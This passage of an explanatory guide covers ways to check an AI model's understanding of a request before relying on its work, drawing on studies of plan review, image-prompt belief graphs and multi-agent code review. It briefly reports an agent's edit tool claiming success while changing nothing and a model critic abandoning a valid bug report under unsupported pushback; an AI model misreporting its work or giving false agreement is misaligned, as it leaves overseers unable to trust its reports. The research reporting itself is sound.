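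In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks the model for each astronaut's average mission length. Some cells in the new column are empty. The steps describing the code show that it divided each astronaut's hours by the number of times "STS" appeared in the list of missions, a label that space shuttle missions have but Apollo and Soyuz missions don't. The journalist edits the step to count the commas in the list and add one, and the model writes new code from the edited steps.

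A restatement written before the code would probably have missed this mistake, which was in how the code counted missions. "I'll divide each astronaut's total hours by their number of missions" is exactly what the journalist wanted. The translated steps describe what the code does rather than what the model intends to do. But they come after the model has done some of the work, so they suit a quick draft better than a change that takes an hour. Wu's AssumptionMiner also starts from finished code, but it lists the choices behind the code instead of its steps.

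The steps are also meant to teach people how to phrase requests. For that to work, the model has to interpret the steps the same way as the original request. When Liu and colleagues fed unedited steps back to the model, the new code gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the other cases, a user who corrected one step might also have changed something else without knowing it.

In a study with 24 people, half used this system and half used one that encouraged them to break down the task themselves and specify the kind of output they wanted. Everyone completed all three spreadsheet tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time, number of requests or workload. When correcting mistakes, those who saw the translated steps built on a partly correct answer 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group, apparently because they could tell which part was right. In one task, the model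 counted the Super Bowls that New Orleans had hosted instead of those it had won, and a participant spotted the words "Host City" in the steps.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Codex often failed on requests that current models handle easily. The technique is still useful with a coding agent:

> Read the code you've just written and list, step by step, what it does to the first row. Name every column it uses. Describe the code, not my request.

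Liu and colleagues used a program to analyse the code, but here the model writes the description, which adds a risk of error. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) describes a model that misread a line of Python before translating it into Java. The line added the next number to a running total only if the number was no larger than the total, and otherwise restarted the total from that number. The model described it as keeping the larger of the old total and the new sum. With a total of 1 and a next number of 3, the code gives 3 but the description gives 4. The model then wrote Java that followed its wrong description. One way to catch this kind of error is to work through one row by hand and compare the result with the actual output.

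### Expected inputs and outputs

Developers can check an agent's understanding without a special system by asking it for example input and output pairs before it writes the code.

> Give me five example inputs and the output you expect for each. Include one where another reasonable reading of my request would give a different output, and show me both outputs. Also include something that must stay the same.

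The developer corrects any wrong outputs, and the agent turns the approved input-output pairs into tests. For the OpenRefine bug, at least one pair has to cover CSV import, or the agent could break CSV import and still pass every test.

Writing the tests before the code doesn't help if the same misreading goes into both and nobody checks the expected outputs.

Asking several models, or the same model several times, can reveal other readings of a task, but only if at least one answer differs. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) describes a task of converting the files in a folder to CSV. Every model's code processed the files at the top level and ignored those in subfolders, so they all failed the same test. If TiCoder had ten such candidates, it would give a test with subfolders a score of 0, and the user would be no more likely to see it than any other test on which the candidates agreed.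 To find an input that every candidate mishandles, the developer can ask what kinds of input might exist in practice, or give the agent a messy folder from their own computer.

### A function signature

A function signature gives a function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. It takes seconds to read and can settle many questions about what the function will do. If the agent proposes `common(a: list[int], b: list[int]) -> set[int]`, the developer knows that the result won't contain repeats, because a set can't hold any. If the result type is `list[int]`, repeats are possible, and the developer needs an example to find out whether the function keeps them.

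Signatures also show whether new code will fit the code around it. In *From What to How* (2026), models received parts of a software design and had to write matching Java. One model gave a method a different name than the design did, and another method took a different date type. Code that relied on the design would have failed to call them. Because models change signatures even when the prompt specifies them, the developer should use the compiler or a type checker to check the finished code against the approved signatures.

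In the same study, a model made a mistake that is visible only in how the types relate to each other. It changed a design for a conference system so that each user could be only one of author, reviewer or co-chair. For a system like this, the developer should ask for the main data types along with the signatures, and check that they can describe a real person, such as a reviewer who has also submitted a paper.

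A signature doesn't show what happens inside the function, so the fix for TSV files and the mistaken fix for every separator-based format could have the same signature.

### One file out of many

When a change affects hundreds of files, the agent can convert one and stop for the developer to review it. This shows how the agent interprets the instructions, and whether it follows the project's conventions and can run the project's tools. The developer should read the changed lines as well as the agent's summary. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an editing command that reported success but left the file unchanged because its search pattern hadn't matched anything.

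Choosing the right file matters as much as choosing the right input for a test. An agent left to choose may pick the simplest file, which has few special cases. It's better to have the agent convert one typical file and one that the developer expects to cause trouble.

> Convert `orders.py` and `legacy_refunds.py`, then stop. List every other file that needs the same change and the search you used to find them. Tell me which ones don't fit the pattern.

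The list is there because a trial file can't show whether the agent will find all the other files. The same study on GitHub issues describes agents that identified the right kind of fix but missed some of the places that needed it. After the full conversion, the developer can search for the old pattern again to find any places the agent missed.

### A throwaway prototype

A prototype is useful when the user can recognise the right behaviour more easily than describe it. The agent builds a rough version with invented data, and the user tries it. If the question is only about layout, a sketch or wireframe takes less work. A working prototype is worth the extra effort when the question is about behaviour over several steps, such as whether a customer can change the delivery address after paying.

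> Build the smallest version I can click through, in a separate folder, with made-up data. Don't connect it to the real database or send any emails. Tell me which parts are fake.

The prototype can look finished while leaving out most of the difficult work. It won't show how the finished program handles thousands of users or a broken connection, or how safely that program stores passwords. In the checkout example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, a prototype with a fake payment service that always responds would never charge anyone twice, so testing it wouldn't reveal whether the finished program could.

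Even if the user likes the prototype, keeping its code is risky, because the agent wrote it to answer a question quickly and may have made choices about storage or security that nobody has checked. It is safer to write down what the user approved, turn the important parts into tests, and have the agent start again from those. The user can then delete the prototype's folder.

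## Checks in visual and interface design

Tests can check some parts of a design, such as whether the text fits its box or a button opens the right page. For most of the rest, such as whether a poster looks friendly, somebody has to look and judge. People also find it hard to describe a look in advance, and often know what they want only when they see it.

A restatement in words is less useful for visual design than for code. "I'll make the home page warm and modern" could describe thousands of pages, including many the user would hate. The model can show more of its understanding with a list of what it expects a picture to contain, a rough layout, or one finished screen.

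### How a belief graph works

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, designed agents that help people write prompts for an image generator. The work came out of Google DeepMind in December 2024. Before generating a picture, the agent sets out what it expects the picture to contain in an editable diagram called a belief graph. For a request for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, a language model builds the graph like this:

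1. It lists the entities, meaning the things in the picture. The breakfast and the table are explicit because the user mentioned them. A fork is implicit, since the user didn't mention one but might want it. Background entities, such as the image style and the time of day, affect the whole scene.
2. It estimates the probability that each entity will appear. The fork gets 35%.
3. It lists each entity's attributes and gives a probability for each possible value. The breakfast has a 9% chance of being American, and the other options include Indian and Faroese.
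4. It lists the relations between entities, such as the breakfast being on the table.
5. It gives every entity, attribute and relation an importance score from 0 to 1. The cuisine matters more than the type of wood because it changes the picture more.

The agent then looks for something both important and uncertain to ask about. One version scores each attribute with this formula:

score = importance of the entity × importance of the attribute × probability that the entity appears × entropy of the possible values

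Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The probability term makes the agent less likely to ask what the fork is made of when there may not be a fork.

In another of the paper's examples, a dog is chasing a rabbit and the agent chooses which detail to ask about. The rabbit's colour has an importance of 0.9, and the probabilities are 25% each for brown and white, 20% for grey and 15% for black. If the remaining 15% is a single colour, the entropy is about 2.3 bits. The rabbit's expression has an importance of 0.5 and is 80% likely to be "scared", which gives an entropy of about 0.9 bits. The entity terms are the same for both, so the agent compares 0.9 × 2.3 ≈ 2.1 with 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5 and asks about the colour. Whether the dog is chasing the rabbit is also important, but the agent doesn't ask about it because it is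 already certain.

A language model writes the question and offers likely answers, such as American, Indian, European or Chinese for the cuisine, or the user can type their own. The agent adds the answer to the prompt and builds a new graph from the longer prompt. It also sets the chosen value to 100% and its importance to zero, so that it won't ask again. In the proposed interface, the user can skip the questions and edit the graph directly, for example by choosing "Indian" from a menu or removing the fork. The next picture uses the updated prompt.

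The agent can still make mistakes when it builds the graph. In one conversation it asked whether the picture should include a cake, although the first prompt had already mentioned one.

### Did the graph help?

Hahn and colleagues tested three agents with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had a detailed description of a target picture, while the agent started from a short description and could ask 15 questions. The targets came from two existing collections, COCO-Captions and ImageInWords, and from DesignBench, a new set of 30 cartoons, artistic photographs and realistic but improbable scenes.

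One of the main measures was VQAScore, defined in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024). A model that can answer questions about images receives a picture and the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", with a description filled in. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Here the question used the detailed description of the target, so a high score meant that, by the model's estimate, the picture matched what the simulated user wanted. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer measure, still uses the same question as one component.

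These are the average scores at the end of the conversations.

| How the agent chose its questions | COCO-Captions | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Formula applied to the graph | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Language model that read the graph | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Language model without the graph | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The paper reports that within five turns, the VQAScore reaches at least twice that of single-turn generation. In the table, the best agent reaches about 2.6 times the single-turn score on COCO-Captions and 2.7 times on DesignBench, but only 1.8 times on ImageInWords.

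The best agent chose its questions without the belief graph, using only the conversation and some general advice on what to ask about. According to the researchers, the agent that read the graph relied too heavily on its importance scores and asked worse questions when those scores were wrong. The results are good evidence for asking questions, but not for using a belief graph to choose them. A graph might still help a person notice and correct an assumption, but the simulated user only answered questions and never edited the graph.

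People also ranked the pictures from the three agents and the single-turn picture by how close they were to the target. In the paper's summary, an agent's picture came first in over 80% of about 550 cases. Random choices would have given 75%, because three of the four pictures came from agents, so comparing the best agent directly with single-turn generation is more useful. On DesignBench, the best agent's picture came first for style in 64% of cases, against 3% for the single-turn picture. On ImageInWords, the two were almost level for content, at 24% and 22%.

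The researchers also surveyed 143 regular users of image generators. About 88% thought a graph of entities could help or was likely to help them, but they had seen only a picture of the feature.

### What the graph leaves out

The belief graph describes the prompts that the agent might write, and Hahn and colleagues warn that it does not describe the image model's distribution of outputs. The 35% for the fork means roughly that the agent would include a fork in about a third of the detailed prompts it might write for this request. If the image model adds a fork to nearly every breakfast it draws, the graph won't show that. It also won't show whether the image model tends to fail to follow a certain kind of instruction or draws a particular object badly.

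The user can learn an image model's habits by generating several pictures from the same prompt. If eight out of ten include a fork that nobody asked for, the user needs to add "no fork" to the prompt and check that the instruction works.

The user's answers can also serve as a checklist for the finished pictures. In one experiment, for each prompt, the researchers turned five answers into yes/no questions, generated ten pictures, and kept the one that scored best. The chosen pictures had an average similarity to the target of 0.784, compared with 0.764 for all the pictures. The gain is small, but unlike the graph, this method can check the picture itself.

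Another weakness is that the agent scores importance as if everyone cared about the same things. A carpenter advertising the table, for example, would want to be asked about the wood.

### Choosing between pictures

Newer work replaces some of the words with images. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks multiple-choice questions with a picture for each answer. When a user requests an app icon for hiking, the system asks what the main element should be and shows mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The user clicks on one, and the system adds the choice to an editable list of requirements.

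The pictures for each question share the same random seed and settings, and their prompts differ only in the feature being asked about. This makes it easier to tell what the user is choosing. The same approach works for drafts from any model. Users can judge layout more easily from three versions of a page that differ only in layout than from three that also differ in colour and font.

In a study, 128 people worked on their own design ideas, half using this system and half writing their own prompts. Those who used the system rated the match between their intention and the result 19.8% higher, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in reported workload. But the system's users found only 53% of its questions useful. They chose "Other" for only 4.6% of their answers, either because the options suited them or because clicking was easier than typing.

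Some people seem to have worked out what they wanted while choosing. One began with a 21-word request for a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed, and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals and pop art. This makes it harder to judge whether the model understood the request, because the user hadn't yet decided part of what they wanted when they wrote it. That may not matter to someone decorating their own bedroom, but a designer working for a client should also compare the result with the client's brief, because the choices could have led them away from it.

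Wen and colleagues also ran tests with simulated users, and the results show that a VQAScore means little on its own. On DesignBench, their system raised the score only from 0.891 to 0.904. The starting score was far above the 0.35 that Hahn and colleagues reported for the same benchmark, probably because the two teams used different image models and scoring set-ups. On a set of professional design tasks, a measure of visual similarity to the target rose from 0.471 to 0.613 while the VQAScore hardly changed (0.675 to 0.678), so a picture can apparently become much more like the target without matching its description any better.

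Other researchers have extended the idea of asking before drawing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask better questions when they can ask only a few. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests the belief graph, among other methods, with users who express themselves badly or change their minds. In *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), a paper on computer-aided design, one agent questions the user and writes a specification, and a second turns that specification into a program that produces the 3D model.

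### From an inventory to a finished design

Interfaces, documents and slides have more structure than a single picture, so the user can check that structure before the model designs anything. If a design already exists, the first step is to inventory it.

> List every element you see in this screenshot, from top to bottom. Indent the ones that belong to a group. Tell me which element you think visitors notice first. Don't suggest changes yet.

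The user checks the inventory for missing elements and wrong groupings. The model may have attached a caption to the wrong photo or mistaken a decorative box for a button. If the model has the page's code, it should list the elements it found only in the code, because these may include menus that visitors never see. For slides, the inventory should also cover what repeats on every slide, such as a logo or page number.

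Next comes a text wireframe, a rough plan of the page made of plain characters.

> Draw the new page as a text wireframe. Keep everything in its real order and groups, and use the actual headings and button labels. Put a star next to anything I didn't ask for.

For a document, an outline serves the same purpose, with a sentence under each heading summarizing the planned section. For slides, the model can write each title as a full sentence that makes the slide's point, so the user can read the titles in order and see whether the argument makes sense.

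Once the structure is right, the model designs one screen, page or slide, preferably a difficult one. For example, a product page with a long name, a missing photo and a discount will expose more problems than a simpler page. The user should look at the rendered page, because problems such as overlapping text are hard to see in code.

The model can then write down the font sizes, colours and spacing that the user approved, and apply them to the other screens. It should list any screen where it had to depart from them. The prototype system in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) helps with this kind of comparison by showing both how the model interpreted the prompt and what the finished interface does.

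### A wireframe that exposes a wrong hierarchy

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants a new home page. Most patients want the first free appointment and don't mind which doctor they see. The model proposes this invented plan:

> The home page will welcome visitors, introduce our doctors and include a prominent button for booking an appointment.

The manager approves it, since it mentions everything she asked for. Then she asks for a wireframe:

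```
+------------------------------------------+
| HILLSIDE CLINIC            Hours | Map   |
+------------------------------------------+
| [ Large photo of the building ]          |
| Welcome to Hillside Clinic               |
+------------------------------------------+
| OUR DOCTORS                              |
|                                          |
|   Dr Adams             Dr Brown          |
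|   Short biography      Short biography   |
|   [ BOOK NOW ]         [ BOOK NOW ]      |
+------------------------------------------+
```

The booking buttons are inside the doctors' profiles, so patients have to choose a doctor before they can look for a time. They also have to scroll past a photo of the building. The model treated booking as part of each doctor's profile, but the manager thinks of it as a service the clinic offers. The difference wasn't clear from the word "prominent", which also describes a large, bright button under each biography.

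She asks the model to put booking first, and it changes the wireframe:

```
+------------------------------------------+
| HILLSIDE CLINIC            Hours | Map   |
+------------------------------------------+
| BOOK AN APPOINTMENT                      |
| Next free time: Tuesday 10:20            |
| [ BOOK NOW ]      Choose a doctor >      |
+------------------------------------------+
| OUR DOCTORS                              |
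|   Dr Adams             Dr Brown          |
|   Short biography      Short biography   |
+------------------------------------------+
```

A more specific plan, such as "each doctor's profile will contain a booking button", could have exposed the same mistake. But the model can leave the button's location out of a written plan without anyone noticing, while in a wireframe it has to put the button somewhere. The wireframe doesn't show colours or how the page will look on a phone, where the columns may be stacked, so the manager needs to see those in the first finished screen.

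### What people can judge from a specification

*LEGOUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied which design decisions people can judge before they see the interface. The LegoUI system builds a written specification in five stages: requirements, layout, interactions, relations between elements, and style. It labels each item as coming from the prompt, the model or the user. The user can accept or reject items and add new ones. In the paper's example, a student designing a magazine-style blog rejects the model's suggestion of a high-contrast logo because she wants readers to focus on the articles.

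Fifteen people tried it, most of them beginners with AI design tools. They could easily judge from text whether a page needed a search bar or a filter, but found layout easier to judge once they could see it. Interactions and relations were the hardest to judge because their effects spread over several pages or states. In one participant's blog, several "Continue reading" links all led to the same placeholder page, and the participant corrected this in the specification after generating the interface. For behaviour like this, a clickable draft is probably a better check than a longer list.

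Several participants felt overloaded by the amount they had to review. LegoUI's interfaces got the highest average rating for matching the prompt, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for Claude. But people were rating finished screens made from the researchers' prompts, so the scores don't measure whether the stages helped anyone catch a misreading of their own request.

In a separate test on 40 prompts, LegoUI missed 8% of the explicit style requirements and at most about 1% of those in any other category. It missed details such as colours and animations, so users should check that these are in the specification.

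### Editing the data behind an interface

A wireframe can look right even when the model has misunderstood the information the interface will hold. Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025) address this in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model* with Jelly, a system that first generates a data model of the task. *Software as Content* (2026) describes how it works. A language model writes a schema, which lists the kinds of things the task involves and how they are linked, and a graph of which items depend on others. Fixed rules then turn these into an interface. Users can change the interface by typing a request or editing it directly, and Jelly translates their edits into changes to the data model.

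Suppose a host uses such a system to plan a dinner party. The AI model assumes that each guest brings one dish, but the host expects couples to bring one between them. A wireframe showing three guests and three dishes wouldn't reveal the problem, but the line "each dish has one guest" in the data model would. Correcting that line before the AI model builds the screens also avoids having to change every screen that uses it. The wireframe is still needed because the data model doesn't specify what should be at the top of the page.

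In *Athena* (2025), a prototype for building apps, the developer and the model work out in conversation a storyboard of the screens, a data model and a rough skeleton of each screen. The system then generates the code from these.

### When to show a picture first

*Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) compares two design tools by following the same fictional user through both. Stitch gives him polished screens straight away, and he starts changing colours and adding filters. MindSpan first describes each screen in one line, then draws rough versions, which he steps through in the order someone would use them. Rough screens make it easier to notice a missing step because there is little else to look at. But a user who has no idea what they want may need something polished to react to.

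The LegoUI paper suggests letting people choose whether to start with a preview or a specification. A user who is still exploring can ask for two or three quick screens, pick out what they like, and throw the screens away. The model then writes an outline or wireframe that includes those preferences, and the user checks it before the model builds the real design. Someone with a fixed brief can skip the preview and start with the outline.

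## How well people catch errors in what the model shows them

In the earlier example of a change across many files, a three-minute plan was well worth the time because the reviewer caught half of all misreadings. If they caught only one in ten, the plan would save less than two minutes on average and wouldn't be worth reading. A plan's value therefore depends heavily on how well people notice what is wrong with it, and the experiments so far are not encouraging.

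### What happened when people could edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved.

The researchers varied people's involvement in planning and in execution separately. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent started, while the rest had to accept the plan as it was. About half of each group could also approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked. That made four groups of 60 to 64 people, and everyone did all six tasks. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

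The researchers chose three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. They graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. The last four columns show how often the task ended in the correct result.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Quality before and after editing | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
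| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | A missing step | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary step | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
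| Average | | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency task. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A few people split the step, and only the groups that could edit the plan ever got the right result.

For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could override that choice during execution succeeded about four times as often as those who weren't involved.

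But editing made all three good plans worse on average, and it significantly lowered the success rate on the alarm task. The harm may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans. The four groups' overall success rates didn't differ significantly. People involved in both stages reported a higher mental load, and those who could edit the plans were less confident in them.

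### People trusted good and bad plans equally

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. Trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups, so editing a plan didn't make people better at judging it. Being involved in execution didn't make them better at judging the results either.

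Someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.50, because half of the plans were flawed. The participants came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone saw the same plans. Averaging their results by task shows that they trusted good and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they seem to have had trouble telling which plans needed changes. That would explain why their edits helped with one flawed plan and made three good ones worse.

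However, the trust measure is harsh in places. The credit card plan lost marks because it didn't include looking up the card's full number. According to the paper's appendix, the agent couldn't complete the task without that step, but the results table shows it succeeded 78% of the time without user involvement. The study still counted people who trusted this plan as wrong. The trip plan got full marks but nearly always failed.

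The participants were also reading plans for requests the researchers had given them, and some of the flaws came from the way this tool turned steps into actions. People reading plans for their own requests know what they meant, so they may be better at noticing when the agent has misunderstood them, but this study didn't test that.

### Explanations and revisions

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study of whether explanations or revisions help people judge a plan. Thirty people read GPT-4o's plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Half of the plans were correct. People judged 76% of the plans correctly without help and 88% when the plan came with an explanation, such as which ball the plan left out.

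This is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because the researchers prepared the explanations themselves and included in each one whether the plan was correct. People who read an explanation had this information before they accepted or rejected the plan, while those without one found out only after deciding. A coding agent can't provide this information if it hasn't detected that its plan is wrong.

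In another condition, people chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on. They judged only 69% of the plans correctly. Their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the planner that offered no revisions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results only weakly suggest that revising a plan can raise trust without improving judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself, and so read the new version less critically.

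### Why reviewers miss things

Language models write bad plans as fluently as good ones. All the flawed plans in the study by He and colleagues had neat, numbered steps and covered most of the request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

Experienced developers can make the same mistake. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in mid-2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Several of the 17 treated the plan as a faithful account of how the agent had worked, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. A developer who does this may miss an error when approving the plan and again when reviewing the work.

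Approval can also become a habit. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, 14 of the 24 participants praised being able to edit the plan, but only two edited it directly. Reading the plan also prompted few new ideas. Of the new requirements people mentioned when using the plan mode, 7% came up after they saw the plan and 37% in answers to the agent's questions. The questions came first, which left less to think of when people saw the plan. But another 10% came up once people saw the spreadsheet, so they had still missed some requirements when reading the plan. A person can approve a plan with one click, while a question like "Which expenses do you want to track?" makes them think of an answer. Yes/no questions are easier to answer without much thought, as some of Aporia's users did.

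Long plans are hard to read closely. In the study by He and colleagues, the plan for booking a TV repair had 18 lines on three levels, with an unnecessary step at the bottom. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". But a short plan can leave out decisions that matter. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent's code included the stop but had no setting for how long it lasted.

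That is an omission, which is harder to see than a written error because the reader has to already have the missing item in mind. The results from He and colleagues fit this, since editing improved the plan that had two transactions in one step but not the plan that lacked a step. With only one plan of each kind, though, the difference could have other causes.

### A procedure for reading a plan

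The following procedure is a response to these problems. It is based on reasoning, and none of the studies above tested it.

1. Before opening the plan, write down two or three things it must contain. Include at least one side effect or one thing that must stay the same, because people easily forget those. It is much harder to think of what is missing after reading a plan that sounds complete.
2. Read the scope, the exclusions and the tests before the steps. A misread goal often shows up there, and the reader is still paying attention.
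3. Find each point that the request left open and compare the agent's choice with what you meant. UCSB Library's *Planning*, a lesson on coding agents, has a suitable example. A user wants to download tide data for California, and the request doesn't specify the period, the units or the reference level for measuring the water's height. The plan has to settle all of these, and the user should check each one.
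4. Ask for a revision and read only the difference. Compare the old and new files with a diff tool, because the agent's own summary of its changes may be incomplete. Then go back to the list from the first step.

Reading only the lines that changed saves a lot of time. Some developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to review all the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. A diff tool shows every changed line, so an unexpected edit is hard to miss.

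*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which looked at plan files in open-source projects, suggests that a plan is probably underspecified if it lacks implementation steps, file locations or a way to validate the work. The reader can send such a plan back without studying it. UCSB Library also advises readers to stop if the plan makes the task look more complicated than they had imagined. They may not yet understand the task well enough to judge the plan.

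### Using the procedure on a plan with an omission

Suppose a developer at a gym gives an agent the request "Let members delete their own accounts." Before opening the plan, she writes down:

> Monthly payment stops. Past invoices stay. Staff can still delete accounts.

The agent's plan is also invented:

> Goal: members can delete their account from the settings page.
>
> 1. Add a "Delete account" button to `settings.html`, with a confirmation box.
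> 2. Add `delete_member()` to `members.py`. It erases the member's login, contact details, payment details and future bookings.
>
> Won't change: past invoices, and the page where staff delete accounts.
>
> Assumption: deletion takes effect immediately.
>
> Tests: a deleted member can't log in, has no future bookings and still has their past invoices.

Every line of this plan is reasonable, and it passes the quick test for steps, files and validation. The developer first looks at the scope and exclusions, where she can check off the invoices and the staff page. Then she reads the tests and finds nothing about payments. The second step erases only the gym's copy of the payment details, so the outside company that collects the monthly fee would keep charging people who no longer have an account.

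Without her list, she could easily have read "payment details" and assumed that the plan covered payments. The agent's tests wouldn't have caught the problem either, because they had the same gap as the plan.

She then checks the one listed assumption, that deletion takes effect immediately, which is what she meant. She asks for a revision:

> The monthly payment must stop too. Change only what that requires.

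The comparison between the two versions shows three new lines:

```
+ Before deleting anything, cancel the member's monthly payment.
+ If that fails, keep the account and show an error.
+ Test: no charge is made after an account has been deleted.
```

The second line contains a new decision, because the agent could also have deleted the account and tried to cancel the payment again later. She might have skimmed past this line in a full plan, but here it is one of only three.

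### Asking a second model to review the plan

A second model can also read the plan before the person does. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* gives GPT-5-Pro the specification for anything tricky and reports that its suggestions improve the plan "surprisingly often". Another developer, in *The Work Behind Delegation*, has two models write plans from similar prompts and borrow each other's good ideas. Where the two plans conflict, at least one probably contains an assumption worth checking.

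A fresh reviewer can check that the plan covers everything in the request and adds nothing the user didn't ask for. If it can read the repository, it can also check that the named functions exist and find other code that depends on them. In the gym example, it could find the code that starts the monthly payment and notice that nothing in the plan cancels that payment. A model may well find this kind of omission more reliably than a tired person.

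The reviewing model has no access to an intention that the user never stated and that appears nowhere in the project. If the gym's owner wants deleted accounts to stay recoverable for 30 days because members often change their minds, the reviewing model has no basis for objecting to immediate deletion. The review might raise the question of whether the owner wants a waiting period, but adding a third or fourth model wouldn't help answer it.

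#### What Adversarial Review measured

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared several ways of having models check each other's work. In their own method, one agent writes the code or plan, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review. The reviewer and the critic exchange comments until they agree, and only then does the first agent make changes. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the reviewer and the critic were fresh copies of the model that wrote the work.

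The tests of this method used three benchmarks. From LiveCodeBench, they used 105 self-contained programming problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs to fix. On SWE-PRBench, the agents review 100 real code changes, and the F1 score measures how well their comments match those of human reviewers. The table includes MARS, an older method in which three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent combines their reviews.

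| Method | LiveCodeBench: solved | SWE-PRBench: F1 | SWE-bench Verified: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| The author reviews its own work | 77% | – | – |
| One fresh reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two fresh reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompts | – | 0.533 | – |

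On the programming problems, one fresh reviewer made no difference and two did no better. Adding a critic seems to have helped, although that setup solved only about five more problems than MARS. On the real bugs, the reviewer and critic together fixed 18 more than the agent did without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

For those bugs, the agents reviewed a written plan and then the code. Qiu and Gill didn't measure the quality of the plans or evaluate plan review separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from plan review. All three benchmarks also compare the work with existing tests or comments, so they don't measure whether a reviewer would notice that a plan differs from what a user privately wanted.

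On SWE-PRBench, the method originally scored worst of all. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. A person who saw only that both agents had approved the change could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The revised prompts require the critic to cite code that contradicts the review or mark its objection as an unproven concern. The reviewer then has to cite code to support or drop the disputed point. This raised the score from 0.457 to 0.533. But the researchers wrote the prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and appear to have tested them on the same 100 changes, so the improvement may be smaller on other changes.

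A reviewer can also make a good plan worse, as people did in the experiment by He and colleagues. One bug fix needed a new option for writing tables in the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request, so the first agent added a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting. Its patch failed the tests, while the agent without a reviewer had solved the task with a smaller patch.

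#### A prompt for the second model

These failures suggest asking the reviewer for evidence and telling it to leave the plan alone. It also needs the user's original words, because if it gets only the first agent's restatement, it may inherit the same misreading. The reviewer prompt for MARS includes another good idea, which is to have the reviewer work out what a correct solution would do before it looks at the proposed one. The user can enforce this by sending the plan separately. The first message contains the request:

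> Here is a request, word for word. Read it and the relevant code, then list what a correct change would have to do. Don't edit anything.

The second contains the plan:

> Here is another agent's plan for that request. What is missing, what did nobody ask for, and which claims about the code are wrong? Cite the request or a file and line for each point. Put anything you can't support under "Questions for the user". Don't rewrite the plan.

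The person still has to read the plan, but can start with the reviewer's questions. Before reading the reviewer's answer, they should list for themselves what the plan must contain, because a confident review can make a plan look complete, just as fluent wording does.

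## Whether the model works from the understanding it described

Suppose the developer at the gym approves the revised plan for deleting accounts. So far she has checked only text, and the value of that text depends on two separate properties, faithfulness and plan compliance. Faithfulness is how closely a model's description of its understanding matches what drives its behaviour. Plan compliance is how closely an agent's actions follow the plan it was given.

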